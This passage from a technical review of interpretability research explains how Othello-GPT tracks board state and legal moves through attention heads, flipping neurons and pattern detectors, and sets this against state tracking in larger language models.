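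Other measurements divided the models into the same two groups. In parity-associative models with three objects, a linear probe gave the right answer a probability of about one third from roughly the second layer onwards. This is the expected result if only the parity is available, because three of the six arrangements have each parity. These models also had attention heads that attended more to odd shuffles than to even ones. Li, Guo and Andreas scored each head by the share of list lengths at which this difference was significant. The top three heads scored 90.1%, 86.4% and 67.1% in a parity-associative model, while no head scored above 3.3% in an associative one. With five objects, the top score was 83.6% in a parity-associative model and 5.9% in an associative one.

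In associative models, accuracy on the parity and on the full arrangement fell below 98% at the same list length, but in parity-associative models, accuracy on the parity stayed above that threshold for longer lists. The associative models generally handled long lists better.

None of the models showed signs of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm. Which of the other two algorithms a model learned could depend on the order of the training data alone. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, but training a model on parity first pushed it towards the parity-associative algorithm. So even a complete trace of one network may not describe another with the same architecture and task. Li, Guo and Andreas also caution that their tests are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that passes may still be using a messier mechanism that produces the same outward pattern.

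### Othello moves don't combine so neatly

Pairing would fit Othello-GPT's size well. Six rounds cover 64 moves, so layers 0 to 5 could compute the board and leave two layers for choosing moves. Moves can be paired because each is a function from boards to boards, and such functions can always be composed in pairs.

The trouble is describing the result. Suppose Black plays D2 and White then plays D1. Here are three possible versions of row D, from D1 to D6, assuming that another line makes a move legal where this row doesn't:

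```
  before           Black D2         White D1
  . . W B W .      . B B B W .      W W W W W .
  . . W B . .      . B B B . .      W B B B . .
  . . W W . .      . B W W . .      W W W W . .
```

D3 starts out white in all three rows. After the two moves it is white, black and white respectively, having changed colour twice in the first row. The combined effect of the two moves on D3 therefore depends on what D4 and D5 held, and with longer runs of discs it would depend on squares further along. Each move can flip discs in up to eight directions, and each further move adds conditions on the outcome of the previous ones. Any series of shuffles of five cups is equivalent to one of only 120 shuffles, but a general description of what a block of Othello moves does may have to be nearly as long as the list of moves.

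The logarithmic result still formally applies, because the board has a finite number of states. But there are about 10^30 ways to fill the board (not all reachable in play), and no network could hold a table giving the result of a block of moves for each one. Mozer and colleagues note that a chain of updates can sometimes be replaced by a single function of the whole list. This works for whether a square is empty, but doesn't seem to work for who owns it.

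The probe results are also evidence against exact pairing. After layer 3, exact pairing would cover the last 16 moves, which is the whole game for only the first 16 of 59 positions. If the probe got every square right in those positions, and elsewhere only the roughly 81% that can be inferred from where discs were placed, its accuracy would average about 86%. Using the recent moves might raise that somewhat, but the probe's actual accuracy is 98.3%. One update per layer would do even worse, since it would cover only four positions by then.

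Instead, each layer from 1 to 6 removes between a third and a half of the mine-and-yours probe's remaining errors. One would expect this if the layers kept correcting a provisional board, with heads copying owners forward and neurons applying flips, all using incomplete information. It isn't proof, because averages over squares and positions can hide an exact method that handles part of the board. Restoring activations position by position, as Li, Guo and Andreas did, would be a more direct test.

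Cao and colleagues found that the network puts the most probability on illegal moves late in the game. A provisional board could also help explain this, because the network has more flips to account for by then but the same number of layers.

### What larger language models do

Language models face the same limit when a text describes a changing situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes hold, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

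Tang and colleagues used linear probes at the last word to look for the contents of all boxes and of the box in question. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all boxes located fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly, against about 12% by chance. The probes for the one box reached nearly 90%, against 50% by chance. The model apparently collects the relevant information in parallel once the question is clear, rather than keeping a running record of every box. It also doesn't seem to replay the changes to one box from layer to layer, since the box's earlier contents weren't easier to read in earlier layers.

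The model handles removal with a shortcut. It marks the removed object with a kind of tag that lowers the object's score in the answer, whichever box the question is about. This works as long as each object occurs only once and never returns, so Tang and colleagues predicted errors in other cases. When a hat was in Box 3 and the instruction was to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When an object was removed and later put into a box again, the error rates were 62% and 1%. Erasing the tag at the best single layer fixed 66% of CodeLlama's errors in the first case but only 24% in the second, where the order of events also matters.

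The tag resembles Othello-GPT's record of occupied squares, which also ignores order. This shortcut is always right in Othello, but with boxes it is right only for texts where order happens not to affect the answer.

These results differ from those on shuffles, possibly because the texts name each object that changes place. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) separates four kinds of update, using variables in a program:

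1. setting a variable once
2. overwriting it with a new value
3. changing it based on its own value, such as adding 5
4. swapping it with another variable

Transformers with 275 million weights, trained on lists of 8 to 256 updates, learned the first two kinds well at those lengths but didn't fully learn lists with swaps. Olmo-3, a pretrained transformer with 7 billion weights, did no better than chance on swaps at any length. Four commercial models available in September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) did well on the first two kinds, but fell to chance on the other two once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

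Models that reason in writing can get around the depth limit. Mozer and colleagues explain that once a model writes an intermediate result as text, it can read that result again from layer 0. Othello-GPT can't write intermediate results because its only tokens are moves.

Othello formally belongs to the easiest of the four classes, which includes any system that can never return to a state it has left. Every move adds a disc, so no position can recur. But the classes describe whether a network as deep and wide as the task requires can handle lists of any length, so we can infer little from them about what fits into eight layers.

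### Why earlier positions store the board

Language models often don't keep a full record of the state, but Othello-GPT keeps one at every move. This is puzzling because training scores each position only on its prediction of the next move, and many discs don't affect which moves are legal next.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this to the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. For the stream at one position and layer, they split the gradient exactly into three parts. The *direct* part comes from the next-move prediction at that position. The *pre-cached* part comes from predictions at later positions, whose attention heads read the stream there. The *shared* part comes from all paths that bypass that point in the stream, but it still affects what the network stores there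 because every position uses the same weights.

A six-layer Othello network was trained twice on the same data in the same order. The first run gave the final probe directions. The second was used to measure how far each part of the gradient moved the readout of a square towards its final value. A disc counted as relevant if flipping it would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence over training.

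| Part of the gradient | Relevant discs | Irrelevant discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant discs, the direct part has no clear effect, but the other two have positive effects. Later moves thus lead earlier positions to store information that those positions don't need themselves. The shared part seems to matter more, though. A disc that is irrelevant in one position is often relevant in others, and the weights that record it in those positions also run in this one.

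Rofin and colleagues also tried *myopic* training, which blocks the pre-cached part by stopping the loss at one position from changing what earlier positions store for it. The resulting Othello network trained less stably, predicted moves less well and had a much poorer record of the board. This fits the depth limit, because if the work takes several layers, earlier positions have to store partial results for later positions to finish, and myopic training no longer trains them to do so. In a toy task that needs two attention layers in sequence, myopic networks got 76% of answers right, while normally trained ones got at least 99%.

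The Othello experiment used one random seed and measured influence for only 16 central squares, at every fourth move. Still, it suggests a partial answer to the open question of why Othello-GPT's board gets less accurate towards the end of the game. In the six-layer network, probes decoded relevant discs better than irrelevant ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The loss of accuracy is therefore probably at least partly because the network doesn't need to track irrelevant discs.

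## How Othello-GPT works out who owns each disc

A disc's owner depends on every flip since it was placed. Garg's baseline, which uses disc placements but ignores flips, gives the correct owner for only 65% of occupied squares. Linear probes are far more accurate, so the network must compute flips somehow.

In Othello-GPT, attention heads seem to copy information about who owns each disc from earlier positions in the move sequence, and MLP neurons then update it for the discs that the latest move flips. Researchers have a rough account of the copying and have measured its error. For the flipping, they have convincing evidence from a few individual neurons, but their one large test failed.

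### Heads that attend to every second move

Copying an owner is harder than copying the fact that a square is occupied, because "mine" and "yours" swap with every move. Let $o_{q,t}$ be +1 if the disc on square *q* is "mine" at position *t* and −1 if it is "yours". If the disc keeps its colour between positions *s* and *t*, and nobody passes, then

$$o_{q,t}=(-1)^{t-s}\,o_{q,s}.$$

An attention head that copies ownership labels from earlier positions has to keep a label that comes from an even number of positions back and reverse one that comes from an odd number. A single head can't do both, because it applies the same OV matrix at every position. If it attended equally to every position in the game, the copied labels would mostly cancel.

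Othello-GPT has separate heads for the two cases, like the layer-0 heads that help mark squares as occupied. "Odd" heads attend to moves an odd number of places back, and "even" heads to moves an even number back, counting the latest move as zero. (These are the "mine" and "yours" heads that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg described.)

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu sorted the heads of their eight-layer network by where they attend. The table gives rounded percentages for each layer.

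| Layer | Odd | Even | Only the first or last moves | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 38 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 87 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 38 | 0 | 13 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 29 | 49 |
| 7 | 0 | 26 | 49 | 24 |

Odd and even heads make up at least three quarters of the heads in layers 1 to 5, where the model computes most of the board state, and are much less common after that. In the early layers they attend to moves across the whole game, and in later layers only to the nearest moves.

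In layer 0, a head can use the learned position vectors to tell odd positions in the move list from even ones. Later heads may need another source for this information. The blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025), which studies a network with 6 million weights that plays on a 6 × 6 board, reports that the position vectors had become unreadable by layer 2. But a linear probe could still separate odd from even positions perfectly from the middle of layer 0 up to layer 6.

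A pass should disrupt this scheme, because one player then moves twice in a row and the labels stop alternating. According to Garg, the input doesn't mark passes. Othello-GPT's top prediction is legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% after a pass, so errors are more than 20 times as common there. This fits a network that counts places, although a pass would also disrupt anything else in the network that depends on whose turn it is.

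### The "flipped" direction

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Most squares don't flip on any given move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore reported the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where *P* is the share of squares marked as flipped that really did flip, and *R* is the share of flipped squares that the probe finds. Here are the scores by layer, in percent:

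| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

The steady rise suggests that the network starts with an estimate and improves it. *othello gpt 1* proposes that the network does this by first marking the squares that a move is likely to capture, then ruling some out, for instance because they are empty. In the 6 × 6 network, probes could read the board from one move earlier almost as well as the current one. Combining that earlier board with the flips gives the current board, except for the disc just placed.

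To test whether the "flipped" direction affects predictions, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg picked a random disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted that direction for its square. The network should then predict the moves that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, which means perfect predictions in at least three quarters of cases. The effect was clear but weaker than when they edited the owner directly.

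It is hard to tell what the edit changed, because a disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who made the move and so is always "yours". The probe for flips may therefore have learned a direction that partly means "yours", and subtracting it would also change the model's representation of who owns the disc. A cleaner test would first remove the part of the "flipped" direction that lies along the "yours" direction, then repeat the edit.

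### Copying owners forward

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposed that the odd and even heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, and that a position counts for more if the disc flipped there. Maar called this the previous colour circuit. A simplified version of the score that it gives to square *q* at position *t* is

$$\text{score}_{q,t}=\sum_{s<t}a_{t-s}\,(-1)^{t-s}\,\big(o_{q,s}-k\,f_{q,s}\big).$$

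Here $a_{t-s}$ is the attention to a position $t-s$ steps back, and $f_{q,s}$ is 1 if the disc flipped at position $s$ and 0 otherwise. A disc that flips at $s$ is "yours" there, so $o_{q,s}$ is −1, the two terms add up, and the position counts $1+k$ times instead of once. A positive score means "mine".

Assuming that attention depends only on distance is reasonable because Maar found that the attention patterns hardly change from game to game, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games. The heads typically attend less to more distant moves.

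An average over old boards sounds like a poor way to find a disc's current owner, but it works better than one might expect. The flips of a single disc always alternate, since a disc that has turned black can next only turn white. If the latest flip has weight $a_1$, the one before it $a_2$, and so on, their contributions add up to

$$\pm\,(a_1-a_2+a_3-\dots).$$

As long as the weights shrink with age, the bracket is positive, so the latest flip decides the result no matter how many came before it. This can fail if the network has recorded an earlier flip incorrectly. It can also fail if the even heads are stronger than the odd ones for that square, because an older flip might then outweigh a newer one.

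Maar checked the proposal against the weights by passing the board directions through each head's OV matrix. For every content *c*, including "flipped", the measure was

$$\cos\!\big(W_{OV}\,w_{q,c},\;w_{q,\text{yours}}-w_{q,\text{mine}}\big).$$

The results largely matched the predicted pattern of keeping and reversing labels, and the "flipped" direction had the largest effect on the colour that the heads write. The heads' output along the "flipped" direction was less expected. The heads in the first four layers cover different regions of the board, so the network needs several of each kind. In one position of a smaller network, He and colleagues likewise found one head that kept labels from moves an even number of places back and another that reversed them from the move before.

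In one of Maar's examples, White has just moved at position 19 and Black is next. The stream represents the disc on D3 as white, or "yours", after layer 0, but as black, or "mine", after the attention heads of layer 1. The disc had turned black at position 16, where layer 0 recorded the flip, but at position 18 the network wrongly labelled it white. If position 18 gets twice as much attention as position 16, but a flip counts three times as much as an ordinary label, the result is still black. Direct attribution by head and position supported this explanation.

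In a broader test on 64,000 games, Maar reduced the stream to its average plus the "mine", "yours" and "flipped" directions, and fed the result to the attention layers. Maar then used the same probe to read each disc's owner from their output with the reduced stream and from their real output. The two readings agreed on 81.8% of discs. Agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, position and square, and differed between the rim of the board and the middle. With the "flipped" direction alone, overall agreement was still 76.8%, so most of the agreement comes from flips.

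These numbers measure agreement with the network's own attention output, including its mistakes, which is the right comparison for a claim about mechanism. But guessing between the two possible answers would already score about 50%, and Maar reports no stronger baseline, such as always giving a square its usual owner at that stage of the game. An agreement of 81.8% also means disagreement on almost one disc in five, or five or six discs on a board with 30.

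Part of the shortfall probably comes from a direction Maar forgot to include, the one for a newly placed disc. Discs that have never flipped depend on it most. The heads may also read other things the reduced stream lacks, such as the input vectors of the moves or the outputs of neurons that respond to a particular move. A second linear copy of the board is a less likely explanation, at least late in the network. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues removed a probe's directions from the stream after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe did no better than chance.

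Maar concluded that the circuit is meaningful but only approximates something more complicated. The test also covers only one layer at a time, using that layer's real input. If researchers replaced several layers in a row, each layer's errors would feed into the next, and nobody has reported how well the network would then predict moves.

### Neurons that flip discs

In the D3 example, the heads have restored D3 to black ("mine"), its colour before White's latest move. That move flipped D3, so "mine" is out of date. The MLP of layer 1 then writes both "D3 is flipped" and "D3 is yours", and direct attribution traces this to a single neuron, L1N1411.

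The squares C2, D3, E4, F5, G6 and H7 lie on one diagonal. Judging by its read weights, neuron L1N1411 fires when someone has just played on F5, G6 or H7, C2 is already "yours", and the discs in between need to flip. Its write weights record the flips. In this case the attention heads and the neuron complement each other well, since the heads supply the board before the move and the neuron updates it.

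L1N421, the neuron that helps record who owns C4, follows a looser rule. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* states it as follows: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, move B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". These squares form a column going down from the top edge. Here are two ways the column might look before and after A4, with M for discs of the player who moves next and Y for those of the player who has just moved:

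```
           flips             no flips
       before   after     before   after
  A4     .        Y         .        Y
  B4     M        Y         M        M
  C4     M        Y         M        M
  D4     M        Y         M        M
  E4     Y        Y         M        M
  F4     .        .         .        .
```

On the right, A4 is legal because of another line, and the column doesn't change. The rule doesn't include the disc at the far end, so L1N421 pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" in both cases.

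The note checks the rule on 50 games in which someone plays A4. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 both end up as "yours", and the neuron fires correctly. In six, one of the two squares is empty, and the neuron doesn't fire. In the other seven, both squares are occupied but at least one is "mine", and the neuron fires incorrectly. So both squares are "yours" in 37 of the 44 games in which it fires.

Later layers correct the wrongly marked squares. These squares settled on "mine" after layer 1 in one game, after layer 3 in four and after layer 4 in two. A square counts as settled once the probe gives one owner a probability above 0.8. L1N421 isn't the only cause of the delay, since in two of these games the probe already classified one of the squares as "yours" after layer 0. The note doesn't identify the components that make the corrections.

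L1N421 doesn't fire when B4 is empty because another neuron, L0N377, fires and strongly inhibits it. Once someone has played B4, heads 1, 4 and 5 of layer 0 carry a large negative signal from the position of B4 to the position of A4, which switches L0N377 off and lets L1N421 fire. This explanation matched all 50 games, in five of which B4 was still empty.

The inhibition is only part of the story, though. These are the inputs to L1N421 from the start of the stream and from layer 0, in one game where it fires and one where B4 is empty:

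| Source | Fires | B4 empty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 1.00 | 1.16 | +0.16 |
| Attention, layer 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 | −1.30 |
| MLP, layer 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 | −1.70 |

L0N377 accounts for the drop in the last row. The attention heads' direct contribution fell by almost as much, and the note doesn't explain why. It also doesn't trace how the neuron stays inactive when C4 is empty or report an ablation of either neuron.

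Two other neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, together supplied about 30% of the change in C4's record, nearly as much as L1N421. Both fire rarely, and both push the records of several squares below A4 towards "yours".

### A test of the flipping neurons

L1N1411 suggested to Maar that the network might have a neuron, or a few, for each way of flipping discs. In Maar's scheme, a rule has three parts:

1. a square that is already "yours", where the line of flipped discs ends
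2. the direction in which the discs flip, starting from the new disc
3. the number of discs in between, from one to six

For example, with C2, "up-left" and one disc, the rule is that someone has just played E4 and D3 has to flip. An 8 × 8 board has 1,036 such combinations. Excluding those that start with a move onto one of the four centre squares, where nobody plays, leaves 960.

Maar assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it didn't. The threshold comes from the GELU function, which never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron that passes must have a positive average activation when the rule applies. Most rules had few or no neurons assigned to them, but some had a great many, especially in later layers.

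In the test, a program worked out which rules applied to a given move, kept the neurons assigned to them, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. For squares where the unaltered network's record changed in that layer, from "not flipped" to "flipped" or the reverse, Maar checked how often the altered network gave the same result. The baseline was a network with all neurons replaced by their averages. In another version, Maar also set each kept neuron to its average activation in cases where its rule applied, to test whether the rules alone were enough.

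Keeping the assigned neurons was no better than keeping none, except in later layers. In those layers, many neurons were assigned to rules, so the program left much of the MLP intact, and the improvement is weak evidence about the rules. The setup did work on the example with L1N1411.

Maar had expected the test to succeed. The weights of many neurons looked right, and in two randomly chosen cases where a disc's record changed to "flipped", a single neuron was responsible. Several explanations could reconcile this evidence with the result.

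The rules may be the wrong ones. L1N421 responds to the latest move and to whether two squares are occupied, but it doesn't check for a "yours" disc at the end of the line. If many neurons work like this, the network also needs neurons that correct the resulting errors. Maar's program would have removed these correcting neurons, because no flip rule describes them. The measure also counted changes from "flipped" back to "not flipped", which can't come from neurons that only flip discs.

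The method of assigning neurons to rules could also be at fault. A neuron that fires in many situations can pass the threshold for a rule that has little to do with it. The threshold also depends only on when a neuron fires, while the test depends on what it writes. Of the four neurons that Singh and colleagues found to fire most reliably when G2 flips, two have outputs that mark G2 as now belonging to the other player, and two do something else related to G2.

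Alternatively, most flips may have no dedicated neuron. If dozens of neurons each contribute a little to a flip, each contribution may fall below the threshold even though together they produce the flip. The two cases with a single responsible neuron would then have been found by luck. Replacing nearly all neurons with their averages is also a drastic intervention, so the remaining neurons may not behave normally.

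Maar adds that the code may have a bug, since only one example was checked thoroughly. Maar suggests repeating the work on a small scale, with one square or one rule, which would be the natural next step.

### A bag of heuristics?

Lin and colleagues (2024) generalized from cases like L1N421 to what they call the bag of heuristics hypothesis. They propose that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is often but not always right, and that the errors mostly cancel when the network adds up the rules' outputs. This is their best guess, and they don't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

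L1N421 fits the hypothesis well. It makes mistakes that other components correct, and Lin and colleagues found that its rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, although one would expect it to if it belonged to a general method. They also followed individual squares through the layers and saw the probe's reading rise and fall repeatedly in layers 0 to 4, across many games. This is weaker evidence, because the probe was trained on layer 6 and may be inaccurate on earlier layers, and because the network's limited depth would force even a tidy algorithm to work with provisional boards.

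Maar considers the failed test mild evidence against the hypothesis, or at least against the idea that individual neurons carry out rules that people can read. The copying circuit seems more uniform, since it applies the same operation to every square and only divides the board among the heads. Singh and colleagues add that the neurons they could describe with short rules are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, while layers 0 to 4, which compute most of the board, look more distributed. Their method may have missed some rules, because it describes neurons with decision trees that check at most four conditions in a row, and a flip of three discs has five: the new disc, the three discs in between and the disc at the end.

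The number of neurons involved doesn't show whether Othello-GPT uses an exact algorithm or heuristics. Each neuron reads fixed directions for particular squares, and an MLP can't reuse one rule across the board, so even an exact algorithm needs a separate copy of each rule for each place. With one neuron per line, the 960 exact flip rules would take up less than half of a layer. A lack of room therefore doesn't force the network to use heuristics, though training may still find them more easily.

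A better test would check whether the weights of the flipping neurons follow a regular pattern. If the network has a general method for flipping, the neurons for parallel lines should have similar weights, shifted across the board. One could replace the flipping neurons in a layer with a single template that has a few adjustable numbers, then check whether the network still represents the board correctly. If the network uses a bag of heuristics instead, the template would need many exceptions.

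The two accounts also predict different mistakes. If the network adds up fallible rules, it should fail in positions where several of them are wrong at once, even early in the game. An example is the right-hand column above with similar columns next to it. If the network copies the board forward and then applies exact flips, it should fail mainly where discs have changed colour many times in quick succession. A program can generate as many positions of both kinds as needed. The network may well combine the two methods, using a fairly uniform method for copying and a collection of rough rules for flipping.

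Othello-GPT's size may also matter. Lin and colleagues point out that it seems much too large for its task, so it has room to memorise many rules, and suggest that a smaller network might have to learn something more systematic.

### Attempts since

Later papers make the flipping mechanism sound better established than it is. Singh and colleagues credit Maar with identifying global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move. That fairly describes the copying circuit, which reads earlier flips and passes on their results. But it doesn't explain how the network determines that a disc has flipped, and Maar's hypothesis about that failed. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues said that Lin and colleagues had found a circuit for the flanking rule, with a neuron that fires after a flanking move. But in seven of the 50 games, L1N421 fired although the column below A4 didn't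 flip in the way the neuron's rule predicts.

The attempts to go further have so far not explained how the network computes flips. *othello gpt 1* set out to explain how it computes the whole board, but narrowed its scope to empty squares after the probes for captured discs did not reveal a mechanism. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained transcoders to stand in for the MLP layers of a six-layer network on a 6 × 6 board, then tried to describe each transcoder feature with a decision tree. The trees could use about 700 facts about the game, including which discs had just flipped and in which directions. In layer 4, where the probes recovered the board most accurately, only 4.1% of the features had a tree with an F1 score above 0.99. Zhang had the impression that most of the unexplained features in that layer compute the directions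 and positions of flips.

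## How the board becomes a prediction of legal moves

Predicting legal moves from the board is easier than computing the board. Whether a move is legal depends only on the current position, so the network can check all the squares at once and doesn't have to fit a chain of updates into eight layers. Researchers understand this part of Othello-GPT better than the part that tracks who owns each square, but the neurons they have found explain only part of it.

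### The patterns that make a move legal

An empty square is a legal move if, in some direction, it borders a line of the opponent's discs with one of the mover's own discs at the far end. Let $E_q$, $Y_q$ and $M_q$ mean that square *q* is empty, yours or mine, and let $q+kd$ be the square *k* steps from *q* in direction *d*. Then

$$\text{legal}_q = E_q\wedge\bigvee_{d}\bigvee_{n=1}^{6}\big(Y_{q+d}\wedge\dots\wedge Y_{q+nd}\wedge M_{q+(n+1)d}\big),$$

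where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and lines that run off the board don't count. Each choice of square, direction and number of discs is a pattern. After "C3, C2", for example, D2 is legal because D2 is empty, D3 is "yours" and D4 is "mine".

A pattern with *n* discs in the middle takes up *n* + 2 squares in a line. If *k* = 7 − *n*, there are 32*k* such patterns along rows and columns and 4*k*² along diagonals, which gives

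$$\sum_{k=1}^{6}\left(32k+4k^2\right)=1{,}036 .$$

These are the same 1,036 lines along which discs flip. Again, only 960 of them can occur in play, 15 to 18 for each playable square.

This suggests a simple design in which each neuron in one set detects a pattern, an "and" of a few squares, and when it fires, raises the logit of the move that pattern allows. Adding up these contributions would then roughly compute the "or".

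### Pattern neurons

L5N1393, the neuron that Nanda examined early on, fits this design. It reads "C0 is empty", "D1 is yours" and "E2 is mine", and mainly raises the logit for C0. *othello gpt 1* reports a similar neuron in its 6 × 6 network, which reads "F2 is empty", "F3 is yours" and "F4 is mine" and writes towards the move F2.

One neuron can respond to several patterns. Suppose a neuron on the diagonal C0, D1, E2, F3 has a bias of −5.5 and these read weights: 2 for "C0 is empty", 2 for "D1 is yours", 2 for "E2 is mine", 1 for "E2 is yours" and 1 for "F3 is mine". The table gives its total input in some positions where C0 is empty.

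| D1 | E2 | F3 | Is C0 legal on this line? | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yours | mine | empty | yes | 0.5 |
| yours | yours | mine | yes | 0.5 |
| yours | yours | empty | no | −0.5 |
| yours | empty | mine | no | −0.5 |
| mine | mine | mine | no | −0.5 |

The input is positive exactly when one of the two shortest patterns on the diagonal is present, and it is never positive when C0 is occupied. A network can therefore use fewer neurons than there are patterns.

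Lin and colleagues searched Othello-GPT for such neurons in 2024. They treated each neuron as a classifier that is positive when its activation exceeds a threshold. A neuron detected a group of patterns if it fired nearly every time one of them was present and rarely otherwise. Some neurons are active in every position, so they pass this test for the group of all patterns without distinguishing one position from another. To exclude these, they counted only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal.

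They found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 positions. The ones in layers 4, 5 and 6 alone cover 75.2% of all patterns. When they lowered the F1 threshold to 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%. If these are percentages of all 1,036 patterns, coverage cannot exceed 92.7%, because 76 patterns never occur. In that case, they found a detector for nearly every pattern that can occur.

To test whether the neurons affect the predictions, Lin and colleagues also ablated them in games where their patterns occur. In layers 3 to 6, removing a neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03 points. These numbers are consistent, since the probability lost by one move has to go to the 50 or so others. The effect is specific to the right move, but small. If there are ten legal moves, each should get 10%, so a typical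 move would keep most of its probability after the network lost one of the neurons that detect it.

An experiment by Nanda suggests why. Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one from H0 to G0, which made C0 illegal. Copying activations from the altered game into the original, one neuron at a time, showed that no single neuron was necessary for C0's high logit. But copying only L5N1393's activation from the original game into the altered one restored 75% of the difference in C0's logit. Other neurons evidently overlap with L5N1393 enough to compensate when it is missing.

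### Why the last layer pushes legal moves down

Pattern neurons in layer 7 have the opposite effect. They fire when a move is legal, but their write weights point strongly against that move. When Lin and colleagues ablated these neurons, the move's probability rose by an average of 15 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues suggest that this comes from the training data. The games pick each move at random among the *K* legal ones, so the expected loss at a position is

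$$L=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{q\ \text{legal}}\ln p_q ,$$

which is lowest when every legal move has probability 1/*K*. Giving a legal move too much probability is therefore a mistake too. With four legal moves, equal logits give each one 25% and a loss of 1.386. If one logit is higher by 1, that move gets 47.5% and the others 17.5% each, and the loss rises to 1.493, although every move the network favours is still legal.

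The simple design adds up the contributions from each line, even though a move needs only one line to be legal. A move that is legal along three lines therefore gets contributions from three sets of neurons instead of one, which can make its logit too high. Neurons in the last layer can correct this by lowering such logits.

This explanation is plausible, but Lin and colleagues haven't tested it, and Nanda's experiment shows that it can't be that simple. In each of Nanda's two games, a different layer-7 neuron pushed strongly against C0. Both neurons became much weaker when Nanda restored L5N1393's activation. If they only evened out the logits, they should have pushed harder as C0's logit rose. Nanda guessed that they help the network cope with dropout. L5N1393 affected C0 much more than its own contribution to the logit would suggest, because it also weakened these neurons.

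### Describing neurons with decision trees

Pattern neurons are those that match a rule chosen in advance. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues used a program to find the rule instead. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from 320 facts about the position: whether each square is mine, yours or empty, which square the latest move was on, and which discs it flipped. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests in sequence, with each test depending on the earlier results, and predicts a fixed activation for each of at most 16 outcomes. The training data came from 6,000 games.

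They measured each tree's accuracy by the share of the neuron's variation that it explains,

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (g_i-\hat g_i)^2}{\sum_i (g_i-\bar g)^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the activation in position *i*, $\hat g_i$ the tree's prediction and $\bar g$ the average activation. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%, had trees with an $R^2$ above 0.7. Decision trees described the neurons better than sparse linear regression and better than RIPPER, an older program that learns lists of rules. That makes sense for neurons that detect combinations, since a linear formula can't express "and".

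The paths through a tree that end in a high activation can be turned into a readable rule for the neuron. Each path is an "and" of conditions, and the rule is an "or" over those paths, like the rule for a legal move. Singh and colleagues released a tool that uses these rules to find neurons by board pattern. Given "C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine", it lists the neurons whose rules are true in that case. They also checked the trees against the weights by comparing the facts each tree uses with the probe directions that best match the neuron's read weights. The trees agreed with the weights better than the other two methods did.

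Four questions are too few to test for the 440 patterns with three or more discs in the middle, though. Some of the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 may therefore follow rules too long for the trees, and others may not follow rules at all. An $R^2$ of 0.7 also leaves up to 30% of a neuron's variation unexplained.

Singh and colleagues then substituted the trees' predictions for the activations of all neurons with an $R^2$ above 0.7 in a group of layers. The network's move predictions stayed accurate, and its probabilities changed little. When they instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average activations, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute, whereas Maar's flip neurons failed a similar comparison.

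The test has two limits. The neurons that the trees describe poorly stayed in place and may have made up for some errors. The trees also read the true board rather than the network's record of it, which makes the test easier to pass. Trees that used the probes' readings predicted activations about as well, but Singh and colleagues didn't use them in the replacement test.

### Removing the neurons for one pattern

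If a neuron detects one pattern, removing the neuron should hurt the model's prediction of a move when that pattern makes the move legal, but not when another pattern does. Singh and colleagues tested this for all 60 playable squares. For each square, they chose two patterns with a single disc in the middle, one on a diagonal and one in a row or column, and randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then zeroed the neurons that the tool listed for the target pattern, both in positions from 500 games that had the target pattern but not the control, and in positions that had the control but not the target.

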